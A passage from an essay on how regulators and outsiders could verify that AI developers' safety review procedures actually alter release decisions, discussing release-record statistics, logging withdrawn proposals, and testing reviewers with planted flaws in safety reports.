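A developer that released six important models a year would take almost five years to reach 29. Its procedure, and probably most of its staff, would have changed by then. Outsiders could get an answer sooner by combining the records of several developers, but one careful company's good record could then obscure the others' failures.

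The calculation also treats each release as independent. If a developer releases five slightly different versions of the same model, it may have made only one decision. Nobody knows whether 10 per cent is the right figure, either. A company that builds only harmless models could have an excellent procedure that never changes anything.

Even a weak record can be informative. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a procedure is equally likely to be sound, altering 10 per cent of decisions, or empty, altering none. After 12 unaltered releases, she should think there is a 78 per cent chance that it is empty, and after 29, just over 95 per cent. One genuine alteration would show that the procedure isn't empty, but a company that knew this could stage a trivial delay every year.

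A good procedure may also work before anyone makes a formal decision, as Karnofsky thought it did with Anthropic's weapons filters. If staff drop a bad idea at that point, the company has nothing to delay later. Developers could document some of this influence by recording proposals as well as decisions, including the proposals staff withdrew and their reasons. An external reviewer could read the list in private, so staff would be less afraid to write down half-formed ideas.

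Testing a procedure with planted problems is faster than waiting for 29 releases. Airports project false images of weapons onto their X-ray screens to see whether staff notice, and undercover inspectors try to carry forbidden objects through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that American screeners had missed 67 of 70 such attempts. The screeners had been carrying out the required procedure on millions of passengers, but the number of bags they checked didn't measure how well they were looking.

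A regulator could test reviewers by planting flaws in a draft safety report, with the agreement of one or two people at the company. She might change a table so that it no longer supported the conclusion, or describe a filter as active when the logs showed that it was off. If reviewers normally catch 80 per cent of serious flaws, the chance that they would miss all of three independent flaws is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The regulator would have to reveal the flaws before anyone used the report to make a decision, and vary them enough that reviewers couldn't learn to recognise planted flaws.

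The people who approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports would probably have failed such a test. But the test shows only whether reviewers notice a problem, not whether managers would act on it when a release is at stake. To learn that, outsiders need to see what the developer did after a real adverse finding. A law could require developers to publish every serious finding, the decision that followed and the date of each, with any dangerous details removed.
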